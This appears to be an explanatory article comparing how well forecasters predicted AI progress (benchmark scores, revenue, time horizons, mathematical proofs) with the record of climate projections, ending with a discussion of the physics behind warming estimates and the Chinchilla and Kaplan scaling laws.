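People forecasting AI did best in a survey by the website AI Digest, which asked 421 people to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. The respondents were an unusual group. AI Digest recruited them mainly through social media and its newsletter, and half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every job better and more cheaply than people.

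The survey covered five benchmarks. RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine learning problems, scored so that the starting program gets 0 and a human expert's solution gets 1. SWE-bench Verified tests the ability to repair real software, Cybench uses tasks from computer security competitions, and OSWorld tests everyday computer work. FrontierMath contains original problems that usually take expert mathematicians hours or days. The survey also asked about the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

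The table shows the median forecasts and results from Epoch AI's review of the survey. The last column is the skill score relative to "no change", calculated from the starting values in the table.

| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Result | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.73 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 |
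| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.98 |
| Combined revenue | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 0.44 |

The average skill on the five benchmarks is 0.79, compared with 0.69 for the climate projections. This comparison is much too favorable to the AI forecasters, because they were looking one year ahead while the climate projections covered several decades, and because the "no change" rule is especially easy to beat on new benchmarks.

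The forecasters also had help from news that came out while the survey was open, from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025. OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported a score of about 24% on FrontierMath, when the previous best was 2%. AI Digest found that the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who answered before the announcement was already too low by the end of 2024. People who answered afterwards gave much higher figures. The combined median of 40% was almost exactly right, but it mixed early forecasts that were far too low with later ones made with better information.

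The announcement also affects the result for SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI reported 71.7% for o3, and the median forecast has a skill of only 0.23 when measured from that score. The RE-Bench result is also uncertain, because it comes from one model on five of the seven problems, and Epoch AI thinks other models might have scored higher.

The forecasts were furthest off on revenue. The survey gave respondents a starting figure that was several months old, and the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The outdated figure explains only part of the error. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and tripling $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, but revenue grew by a factor of about 4.8.

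Forecasts of AI's wider effects varied in accuracy. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' cybersecurity risk from low to medium, and a 65% chance that it would do the same for their ability to act autonomously. Both happened. The median respondent gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to "high", which Epoch AI also counts as having happened. Respondents expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

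Other forecasters made very different predictions of the same FrontierMath score. On Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024), the median forecast from a group of 15 was about 66%, which was far too high. In mid-2025, a much larger panel of experts predicted 31%, which was too low even though they had six more months of evidence than the AI Digest respondents.

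### Several years ahead: the expert panel

That panel is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute set up in 2025. It has 339 experts, including leading computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy researchers, and it also surveys superforecasters and the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the panel's first forecasts, including those for FrontierMath, on which the best score was 19% when the survey began.

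The experts thought the actual score had a 25% chance of falling below the middle range shown in the table and a 25% chance of falling above it. The figures are medians across the panel.

| Date | Public | Experts | Experts' middle range | Best score reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 27% | 31% | 23–41% | about 41% |
| End of 2027 | 38% | 55% | 38–70% | 94% by September 2026 |
| End of 2030 | 50% | 75% | 52–93% | 94% by September 2026 |

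The experts' forecast for the end of 2025 was low, but the result was just inside their middle range. They had expected much slower progress, and their error grew quickly with the length of the forecast. By September 2026, AI had passed the score they expected for 2030. It had also passed 93%, a score they had given AI only a one-in-four chance of exceeding by 2030.

A later survey underestimated how quickly AI would improve at programming. Between November 20 and December 20, 2025, the panel predicted the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark. The experts' median forecast was 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

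This forecast was wrong, but the benchmark makes the error look larger than it was. A reader's comment under the article points out that the set had only 15 hard problems, so each was worth almost 7 percentage points. GPT-5.2 solved five, while earlier models had solved three between them and no more than one each. The record score therefore rose from about 7% to 33%, although GPT-5.2 solved only two more problems than the earlier models had collectively.

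### AI 2027 and the time horizon

*AI 2027*, by contrast, predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their scenario with what happened in its first year and expressed each result as a percentage of the predicted pace. For example, a change that took 18 months instead of the predicted 12 would be at about 67%. Their overall estimate in February 2026 was about 65%, and a preliminary update in July raised it to about 75%.

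The scenario's accuracy varied a good deal between measures. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would reach 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. METR's time horizon rose at 104% of the pace predicted by a central run of the scenario's original model, but at only 66% of the pace shown in the published graph, which contained an error.

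Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own forecast, so the result calls for some caution, especially since it depends on the averaging method. They grouped similar predictions together before averaging. Counting every prediction separately would have raised the February figure to 75% or 84%, depending on whether they took the mean or the median. Even the lowest figure is a fairly good result for such a detailed scenario, but one year of data provides little evidence about its central claim, that AI will automate AI research and then improve extremely fast.

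Forecasts of the time horizon in 2026 have tended to be too low. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) is a useful example because Ajeya Cotra of METR, who wrote it, had come third among the 421 people in the AI Digest survey. In January 2026 the best model could complete software tasks about five hours long half the time. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra allowed for a recent acceleration and predicted 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than 40.

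In February METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6. The estimate was very rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model properly. Cotra relied more on the model's results on individual tasks. Of the 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, the model had solved 14 at least some of the time. By early March she expected the time horizon to exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. She gave up her January forecast before it had failed, and METR may not have enough long tasks to determine exactly how wrong it was.

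The LEAP panel made a similar forecast in April and May 2026, using the stricter standard of an 80% success rate. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. The record when the survey began was 1.5 hours. Before the survey closed, METR measured a new model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, roughly 20 minutes below both medians, with more than seven months of the year left.

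### Which forecasters did best, and on which questions?

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd, a member of the LEAP panel, compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. Experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. A reader who took what the leaders predicted for the next six months and expected it to happen in six to 18 months would have been about right.

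Of the five formal forecasts Todd graded, three were within his stated range and two were much too low. He had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026, but it passed that score a year early. He had predicted 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro for the same date, but AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

The ranking is plausible, but progress has been unusually fast, which makes the people who expected the most progress look best, whether or not they understood the reasons for it. The gap between experts and superforecasters has also narrowed. It was large in the 2022 tournament, but the two groups gave similar forecasts for FrontierMath in 2025, and in 2026 the superforecasters expected slightly longer time horizons than the experts did. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

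Following the latest results closely seems to have mattered more for forecasters' accuracy than which group they belonged to. The Hypermind forecasters overlooked an improvement that published methods already made possible, and some superforecasters overlooked the Minerva model. Respondents to the AI Digest survey raised their FrontierMath forecasts after OpenAI announced o3, and their new forecasts were much closer to the actual result.

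Forecasters did best on questions about an established benchmark one year ahead, though even there errors of 10 or 20 percentage points were common. When they forecast the same benchmarks several years ahead, AI often reached the predicted scores years early. Revenue was hard to forecast even one year ahead. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue at the end of 2026, and Todd reports that they had passed $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027* forecast too little revenue for September 2026. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

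Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on national output or employment so far. This was easier to forecast because it was close to "no change", but it shows that people who underestimated AI's abilities did not necessarily underestimate its effects.

Several of these exercises collected written reasons as well as numbers, which help explain particular misses. For example, Murphy and colleagues report that LEAP respondents with low forecasts for FrontierMath commonly thought the fastest progress was already over. But a reason like that doesn't specify how much computing power the forecaster assumed, so we can't use it to make the kind of correction that Hausfather and colleagues made for emissions.

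### Mathematics

The largest forecasting errors were about unsolved problems in mathematics. The best known of these problems are the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000. Mathematicians had solved only one of them by 2025.

In December 2024, a survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences when AI would solve a problem of the same rank as the Navier–Stokes prize problem. Todd reports that their median answer was about 2054, 30 years later. OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, 21 months after the survey, by showing that the equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The prize version of the problem allows such a force, as Quanta Magazine explains.

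A second followed in November, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. He wrote it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct and that it proved the right statement. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes a separate check of all 175,187 files, which found no errors.

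The 2054 date may not have been carefully considered. AI Impacts, which runs the survey, warns in its *FAQ* that answers are sensitive to how it frames the questions. But the LEAP panel also underestimated the pace of progress, despite having an easier target and much more recent evidence. In August and September 2025, its experts' median estimates of the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040 (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). Todd's estimate was 7% by December 2027.

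One event can't refute a 10% forecast, and the experts disagreed widely. A quarter of them gave at least a 50% chance by 2030. Those with low estimates often noted that people had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. Many also doubted that success at the Mathematical Olympiad meant much, because its problems can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career.

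Whether the proofs count depends on the exact wording of the forecasting question. In Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035. That question requires an AI system to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. The Riemann proof clearly meets LEAP's standard of substantial help, but Alpöge's part in it could disqualify it on Metaculus.

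Forecasters had less evidence for predicting new proofs than for predicting benchmark scores. They could watch scores on FrontierMath rise from one model to the next, but there was no partial score for the Riemann hypothesis. They had to judge how much harder it was to prove something new than to solve a difficult problem with a known answer, and Todd says he expected that gap to be larger than it was.

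## Do forecasters in the two fields err in one direction?

Forecasters in neither field err consistently in one direction. Climate scientists projected too little ice loss in the Arctic and, in some reports, too little sea level rise, but their projections of global temperature were sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Recent forecasts of AI benchmark scores were mostly too low, while several famous predictions about AI were far too optimistic. The errors have changed too much over time for readers to correct new forecasts with a fixed adjustment.

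### The argument that climate scientists play things down

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) argue in *Climate change prediction* that climate scientists lean towards estimates that are too mild, a tendency they call "erring on the side of least drama". Critics often accuse the scientists of the opposite, alarmism.

Brysse and colleagues argue that because scientists admire restraint and distrust emotion, they tend to demand more evidence for an alarming result than for a mild one. They also think scientists fear predicting a disaster that doesn't happen more than they fear underestimating one, and that this makes their forecasts lean low. In February 1992, for example, NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, no hole appeared, and a newspaper editorial accused the agency of crying wolf. NASA became more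 cautious about press releases afterwards.

Political attacks may add to this caution, but Brysse and colleagues don't think they are the main cause. In the 1980s many geologists resisted the idea that a meteorite had killed the dinosaurs, partly because it seemed too dramatic, and no industry or party had a stake in that question.

Committees may be more cautious than individuals. Before the IPCC's 2007 report, observers had found that parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet were changing much faster than in the models. The team writing the report no longer trusted the models on this point and could not agree on a replacement, so it assumed that ice would keep flowing into the sea at a roughly constant rate, and projected a sea level rise of 18 to 59 cm by 2100. Soon afterwards, individual scientists published estimates of up to two metres. Several members of the team said in interviews that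 they had made the best judgement they could with the available evidence. Brysse and colleagues accept that this may be true, but point out that the team chose a less alarming option than the alternatives.

The 2007 case also has a simpler explanation. Faster ice flow adds water to the sea, so a projection that leaves it out will tend to be too low, whether or not its authors wanted to avoid dramatic claims. To tell whether climate scientists lean towards mild forecasts, we have to compare their forecasts with what happened.

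### Sea level

In 2001 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 mm a year. Satellites measured 3.3 mm a year between 1993 and 2006. Brysse and colleagues use this as one of their main examples of underestimation, but they also cite a 2008 review by Roger Pielke Jr., which found that the sea had risen faster than two of three earlier IPCC reports forecast and more slowly than the middle forecast of the first report, from 1990.

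A longer comparison is more favourable to the IPCC. In 1996 it projected that sea level would rise by almost 8 cm over the next 30 years, and the actual rise was about 9 cm, according to Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*. That is a skill score of nearly 0.9 relative to a forecast of no change. But the projection underestimated the water from melting ice sheets by more than 2 cm, so its estimates of the other contributions must have been about 1 cm too high in total. These errors partly cancelled, as errors did in some of the early temperature projections.

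The IPCC's 2013 projections of sea-level rise were slightly too high. They implied a rise of about 4 mm a year from 2007 to 2022, compared with a measured 3.7 mm, and they overestimated the contribution from ice and water on land. In the 1990s the IPCC clearly underestimated the ice sheets' contribution, but it did not keep making the same error.

### Arctic sea ice

Arctic sea ice provides better evidence of a one-sided error. In *Trends in Arctic sea ice extent from CMIP5, CMIP3 and observations*, Stroeve, Kattsov and colleagues (2012) compared observed ice extent in September, when it is smallest, with simulations from two generations of climate models. Between 1979 and 2011, the Arctic lost 0.84 million square kilometres of September ice per decade. The average simulated loss was 0.35 million in the CMIP3 models, or 42% of the observed loss, and 0.50 million in the newer CMIP5 models,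 or 60%.

Chance could explain some of the gap. Modellers often run the same model several times from slightly different starting states, and the amount of ice lost differs from run to run. Of the 56 CMIP5 runs, six lost ice faster than the real Arctic and nine showed no statistically significant loss. There is also only one real Arctic, and it may have lost ice unusually fast by chance. Still, nearly all the models lost ice more slowly than observed.

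The next generation of models, CMIP6, came closer to the observed ice loss. Notz and the SIMIP Community (2020), in *Arctic Sea Ice in CMIP6*, measured how much ice each model lost per tonne of carbon dioxide emitted. Only three of 40 CMIP5 models lost more than the real Arctic, compared with ten of 40 CMIP6 models. But many of the models with realistic ice loss produced it by warming the whole planet too much, the same "hot model" problem. Only 13 of the 40 CMIP6 models gave plausible figures for both ice and global temperature.

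Researchers disagree about whether the models still underestimate the loss of Arctic sea ice. *Climate Models Underestimate the Sensitivity of Arctic Sea Ice to Carbon Emissions* (Diebold and Rudebusch, 2023) used data up to 2019 and found that real ice was considerably more sensitive to emissions than ice in the CMIP5 and CMIP6 models. RealClimate's *Predicted Arctic sea ice trends over time* (2025) says the models' trends went from "much too stable to about right".

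A recent slowdown in Arctic sea ice loss may have narrowed the gap between the long-run trend and what the models projected. *Minimal Arctic sea ice loss in the last 20 years* (England, Polvani and colleagues, 2025) reports that the loss slowed markedly over the past two decades, and that CMIP5 and CMIP6 models produce such pauses fairly often. The slowdown also made some bolder forecasts look worse. US Navy researchers had warned that the summer ice could disappear in as little as seven years, according to RealClimate. In 2025 about half of the late-1970s extent remained at the end of summer (England, 2025, *Why the recent slowdown in Arctic sea ice loss is only temporary*).

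Past projections of global temperature do not fit the "least drama" argument. Hausfather and colleagues found no evidence that the models had systematically overestimated or underestimated warming, and more of the failed projections were too warm than too cool. If a preference for mild results affected the whole field, it should appear in projections of warming, the field's most prominent number. The evidence fits a narrower claim, that scientists underestimated ice loss while they understood it poorly.

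### Why recent AI forecasts were too low

AI forecasters have no equivalent of the IPCC to make them cautious, and many who underestimated progress expected AI to transform the world. Todd gives two more specific reasons for his own errors.

AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace would last. Todd often forecast a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. This is a sensible way to treat a short burst of growth, since many bursts end, but the faster trend continued and his forecasts were too low. He also gave too little weight to the possibility that progress would speed up again.

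His other mistake was to read benchmark scores as if each percentage point were equally hard to gain. Scores often follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the top. The simplest such curve is the logistic curve, on which the odds of success, rather than the score, grow by a constant factor:

odds = score ÷ (1 − score)

A rise in score from 2% to 4% multiplies the odds by about 2.04, from 2 to 98 up to 4 to 96. A rise from 10% to 20% is a step of nearly the same size, since it multiplies the odds by 2.25, while a rise from 10% to 12% multiplies them by only 1.23. Someone who sees the rise from 2% to 4% as a gain of only two points will therefore expect far too little from the next few steps.

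The table extrapolates a one-year rise from 2% to 4% in two ways, by adding 2 percentage points each year and by multiplying the odds by 2.04 each year.

| Years from the start | Straight line | Constant growth in the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 6% | 8% |
| 3 | 8% | 15% |
| 4 | 10% | 26% |
| 5 | 12% | 42% |
| 6 | 14% | 60% |

The two methods give nearly the same score in the second year, but by the sixth year one gives a score more than four times the other's. This may help explain why forecasters did reasonably well one year ahead and much worse several years ahead.

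Forecasts based on a logistic curve can still be wrong. Some respondents to the AI Digest survey argued that SWE-bench Verified was on the steep part of its curve and would soon be nearly saturated, but the score fell short of the median forecast. Epoch AI found their reasoning sound and could not fully explain the shortfall.

Epoch AI thinks forecasts for Cybench, the computer security benchmark, were too low partly because respondents expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores for fear of scrutiny.

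AI forecasting also shows some sign of a "least drama" effect. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who predicted AI's recent progress in mathematics. When Schmidt made the forecast in July 2025, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Forecasters who care about their reputation might well hold back a forecast to avoid such a response, but we can't tell from one exchange how many did.

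### Predictions that were too optimistic

Earlier AI forecasters are known for the opposite error, expecting progress too soon. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man could do within 20 years. In 1985 no machine came close. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him.

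Later predictions were narrower but also failed. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still employ radiologists and train new ones. In 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million driverless taxis on the road the following year. Tesla began a small service in Austin in 2025, with an employee in each car.

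The leaders of AI companies have made similar predictions since 2024. That year Musk said AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, a prediction too vague to grade. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. Most companies were still far from that in September. But these errors are much smaller than Simon's, and Todd's comparison suggests that what the leaders predicted typically happened no more than a year late.

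We should be careful about comparing these predictions with the surveys. People repeat a famous scientist's prediction because it was bold and wrong, whereas a survey records every answer. The list above therefore shows that experts can be far too optimistic about AI, but not how often they are.

### Too low on benchmarks, too high on effects?

Forecasters may underestimate how well AI will do on tests and overestimate its effects on the world, which would reconcile the two records. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who wrote that models become impressive as fast as the optimists predict but useful only as fast as the sceptics predict.

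Forecasters badly underestimated AI revenue, which is a good test because customers pay for AI that they find useful. Much as Todd did in his first error, they expected growth to be slower than it was. They also underestimated AI's use at work. Todd reports that most members of the LEAP panel expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%.

Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would barely change national output or employment, but respondents to the AI Digest survey overestimated public concern about AI. The surveys therefore don't support a general rule that forecasts of AI's effects are too high.

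Simon, Hinton and Musk each wrongly predicted that machines would take over all of a job. AI that does a tenth of an employee's work can bring in revenue as soon as a company pays for it. To replace the employee, it must also do the other nine tenths, including rare and dangerous cases, and regulators and customers often have to accept it. A car that can drive itself on 99% of journeys still needs a driver for the rest. Forecasters probably tend to underestimate how quickly partial use will spread and to expect full replacement too soon, though a handful of famous failures is thin evidence that they expect full replacement too soon.

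### Can readers correct for the errors?

Correcting a forecast for past errors works only if the next error is similar. The Arctic lost ice 2.4 times as fast as the average CMIP3 model showed. Multiplying the average from CMIP5, the next generation of models, by 2.4 would have raised it from 0.50 to 1.20 million square kilometres per decade. The real loss was 0.84 million, so the corrected figure would have been 0.36 million too high, while the original was 0.34 million too low. Modellers study their mistakes and change their models, so a correction based on one generation can be out of date for the next. Global temperature forecasts had no consistent error to correct.

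AI forecasters change their methods even faster. The forecasts from Steinhardt's contest were far too low in 2022, but his own forecasts for the following year were close to the results. Different groups can also err in opposite directions on the same question. They did so on the FrontierMath score for 2025, where raising every forecast would have made some worse.

Correcting a forecaster's method makes more sense than adding a fixed amount to the result. Someone who extends benchmark scores in a straight line should use the odds instead, and someone who assumes that a faster trend will end should have a reason for it. Todd says he had fixed both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. He now thinks one of those later forecasts, a median of $225 billion in annual revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026, may be too high.

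## What theory stands behind warming projections and AI scaling laws?

Climate scientists can derive a rough warming projection from well-tested physics, and the result is close to measured warming. AI researchers have no comparable derivation for scaling laws. They found them by fitting curves to the results of training runs, and they still disagree about why the curves fit. The fitted exponents are fairly precise, more so than the best estimate of climate sensitivity, but forecasters can't tell from a close fit how far beyond the tested range the curve will hold.

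### From carbon dioxide to temperature

The Earth takes in energy as sunlight and sends it back to space as infrared light. Carbon dioxide in the air absorbs some of that infrared. When the air contains more carbon dioxide, the infrared that escapes comes from higher up, where the air is colder and radiates less. The Earth then gains more energy than it loses, and it warms until the two balance again.

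At the wavelengths carbon dioxide absorbs best, the air already stops nearly all the infrared rising from the ground. Extra gas has most of its effect at neighbouring wavelengths, where it absorbs more weakly, and each doubling widens the blocked band by about the same amount. Forcing therefore grows with the logarithm of the concentration. Climate scientists often use an approximation that Gunnar Myhre and colleagues published in 1998:

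forcing = 5.35 × ln(C ÷ C₀)

Here C is the new concentration, C₀ is the old one and ln is the natural logarithm. For a doubling, the logarithm is 0.693 and the forcing is 3.7 watts per square metre. The number 5.35 comes from calculations of how air absorbs infrared, based on laboratory measurements of the gases, and was not fitted to the temperature record.

The next step uses the feedback parameter, the number of extra watts per square metre that the Earth sends to space for each degree it warms. If nothing changed except temperature, the parameter would be about 3.2, and doubling carbon dioxide would warm the Earth by 3.7 ÷ 3.2, or about 1.2°C. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas, and melting snow and ice uncover darker surfaces that absorb more sunlight. These and other effects lower the parameter to about 1.23, the value that matches the IPCC's best estimate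 of 3°C for climate sensitivity.

eventual warming = forcing ÷ feedback parameter

While the climate is still adjusting, part of the forcing goes into heating the oceans, so the surface has warmed less than this:

warming so far = (forcing − ocean heat uptake) ÷ feedback parameter

Before industrialisation the air held about 280 parts per million of carbon dioxide, and in 2025 it held about 425. The ratio is 1.52, its natural logarithm is 0.417, and the forcing is 5.35 × 0.417, or 2.23 watts per square metre. Dividing by 1.23 watts per square metre per degree gives 1.8°C of eventual warming if the concentration stayed at that level. The Earth is currently taking up about 1 watt per square metre, nearly all of it in the oceans. Subtracting this from the forcing leaves 1.23 watts per square metre, and the same division gives 1.0°C of warming so far.

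Observed warming in 2025 was 1.39°C. Much of the gap between the calculated and observed warming arises because the calculation includes only carbon dioxide. The IPCC estimated in its 2021 report that methane, ozone, nitrous oxide and industrial gases had added about 1.6 watts per square metre to the forcing by 2019, while aerosols had removed about 1.1. Including these effects raises the forcing to about 2.7 and the calculated warming to 1.4°C.

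The match is partly luck. The IPCC's range for aerosol cooling is 0.4 to 1.7 watts per square metre, and the same calculation gives 2.0°C with the low value and 0.9°C with the high one. The match is also not an independent test, because the IPCC used observed warming as part of its evidence for climate sensitivity.

To project future warming, we also need to know how much heat the oceans will take up. Hausfather and colleagues note that when forcing grows steadily, feedbacks and ocean heat uptake together set a roughly constant ratio of warming to forcing. A forecaster can then use the transient climate response, for which the IPCC's best estimate is 1.8°C, without calculating ocean heat uptake separately. With 2.7 watts per square metre of forcing, this gives 1.8 × 2.7 ÷ 3.7, or about 1.3°C.

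Scientists had the main parts of this calculation long before the warming was visible. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated by hand that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the Earth by 5°C or 6°C. He had only crude measurements of how the gas absorbs infrared, and his figure was too high. In 1967 Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald modelled radiation and rising warm air in a single column of air, and found that the same doubling would cause about 2.3°C of warming. Most of the early 1970s projections took their climate sensitivity from models of this kind or from early general circulation models. Using 2.3°C instead of 3°C in the calculation above gives about 1.1°C of warming so far. That is somewhat too low, but Manabe and Wetherald published their figure when there was no clear warming to fit it to.

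Their model also predicted that the stratosphere would cool while the surface warmed, and weather balloons and satellites later measured this cooling. A brighter sun would have warmed both. A theory that gives the mechanism can therefore be tested against more than surface temperature, unlike a curve fitted only to surface temperatures.

### Clouds and the range for climate sensitivity

Climate models combine physics with approximations. Modellers divide the atmosphere into boxes, commonly about 100 km wide. Most clouds are much smaller than that, so modellers use approximate formulas for the average effect of the clouds in a box. Some numbers in these formulas are uncertain, and modellers adjust, or "tune", them until the model produces a realistic present-day climate.

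Low clouds reflect sunlight, high, thin clouds trap heat, and warming can change the amount of each. The IPCC estimated in 2021 that changes in clouds lower the feedback parameter by about 0.4, with a range from a 0.1 increase to a 0.9 decrease. If everything else stayed the same, climate sensitivity would be about 2.1°C with the 0.1 increase and about 5°C with the 0.9 decrease.

Faster computers did little for decades to narrow the estimated range of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. In 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences put it between 1.5°C and 4.5°C, and the IPCC gave the same range in 2013. In 2021 the IPCC narrowed the likely range to between 2.5°C and 4°C, with a very likely range of 2°C to 5°C, by combining studies of clouds and other feedbacks with the temperature record and evidence about ancient climates. Physics alone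 is enough to show that each doubling will warm the Earth by a few degrees, but not yet enough to show whether that means 2.5°C or 4°C.

### The Chinchilla formula

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14%.

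The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models at Google's AI company DeepMind. The models had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The researchers fitted the final losses with this formula:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

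E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can be sure which word a writer will choose next. The second term is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training for a limited time on a limited amount of text. Learning theory suggested this division into three parts. It also suggested exponents of about 0.5, based on results for simpler networks and for the training method. The fitted exponents were well below 0.5, so they are measurements that the theory did not predict.

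Hoffmann and colleagues used the formula to decide how to spend a fixed amount of training compute, which is roughly 6 × N × D. DeepMind had already trained Gopher. The formula suggested that a smaller model trained on more text would do better than Gopher with about the same compute, so they trained one and named it Chinchilla. The table applies the published constants to both models.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
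|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Floor | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Extra loss from limited size | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Extra loss from limited training | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Calculated loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Gopher's larger size lowers its loss by 0.03 relative to Chinchilla, but its shorter training raises the loss by 0.09. Chinchilla did perform better, averaging 67.5% on MMLU, more than 7 percentage points above Gopher.

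### Why the fitted numbers changed

Two years earlier, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI, 2020) had reported exponents of 0.076 for model size, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute. With ten times the compute, its results favoured a model 5.5 times as large trained on 1.8 times as much text, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both about equally, by a factor of about 3.2. Many developers followed the earlier advice and built models that were too large for the amount of text they were trained on.

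The exponents differ partly because the 2020 formulas leave out the floor. Kaplan and colleagues knew that the loss could not fall to zero, but saw no sign of flattening in their data. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) shows that leaving out the floor can make an exponent look less than half its true size.

Training changes a model's parameters in steps, and developers usually shrink the steps towards the end of a run, which lowers the final loss. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI used the same schedule for shrinking the steps in all their models, so their losses for smaller amounts of text came from the middle of longer runs, before the steps had shrunk. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, this made training on less text look worse than it was and also contributed to the mistaken advice.

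The OpenAI models were also much smaller, many of them below 100 million parameters, and the team did not count the parameters that store the vocabulary, which make up a large share of a small model. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) tested how much this matters by simulating 20 small models that followed the Chinchilla formula exactly and then counting their parameters OpenAI's way. The best model size appeared to grow with compute raised to a power close to 0.73, the figure that Kaplan and colleagues had found. Researchers can therefore derive two different laws from the same curve, depending on which part of it they measure and how they count parameters.

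The Chinchilla constants contained an error too. Without the original data, *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published graph. It refitted the formula to these points and got a floor of 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37.

"Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt" found two reasons why its results differed from DeepMind's. The first is that DeepMind's fitting program stopped before it reached the best fit, which one of the lead researchers confirmed. The early stop also explained the very narrow error range on one of the published results, which would have required about 600,000 training runs to justify. The second is that DeepMind's paper rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which overstates the data term by about 13% for a typical run.

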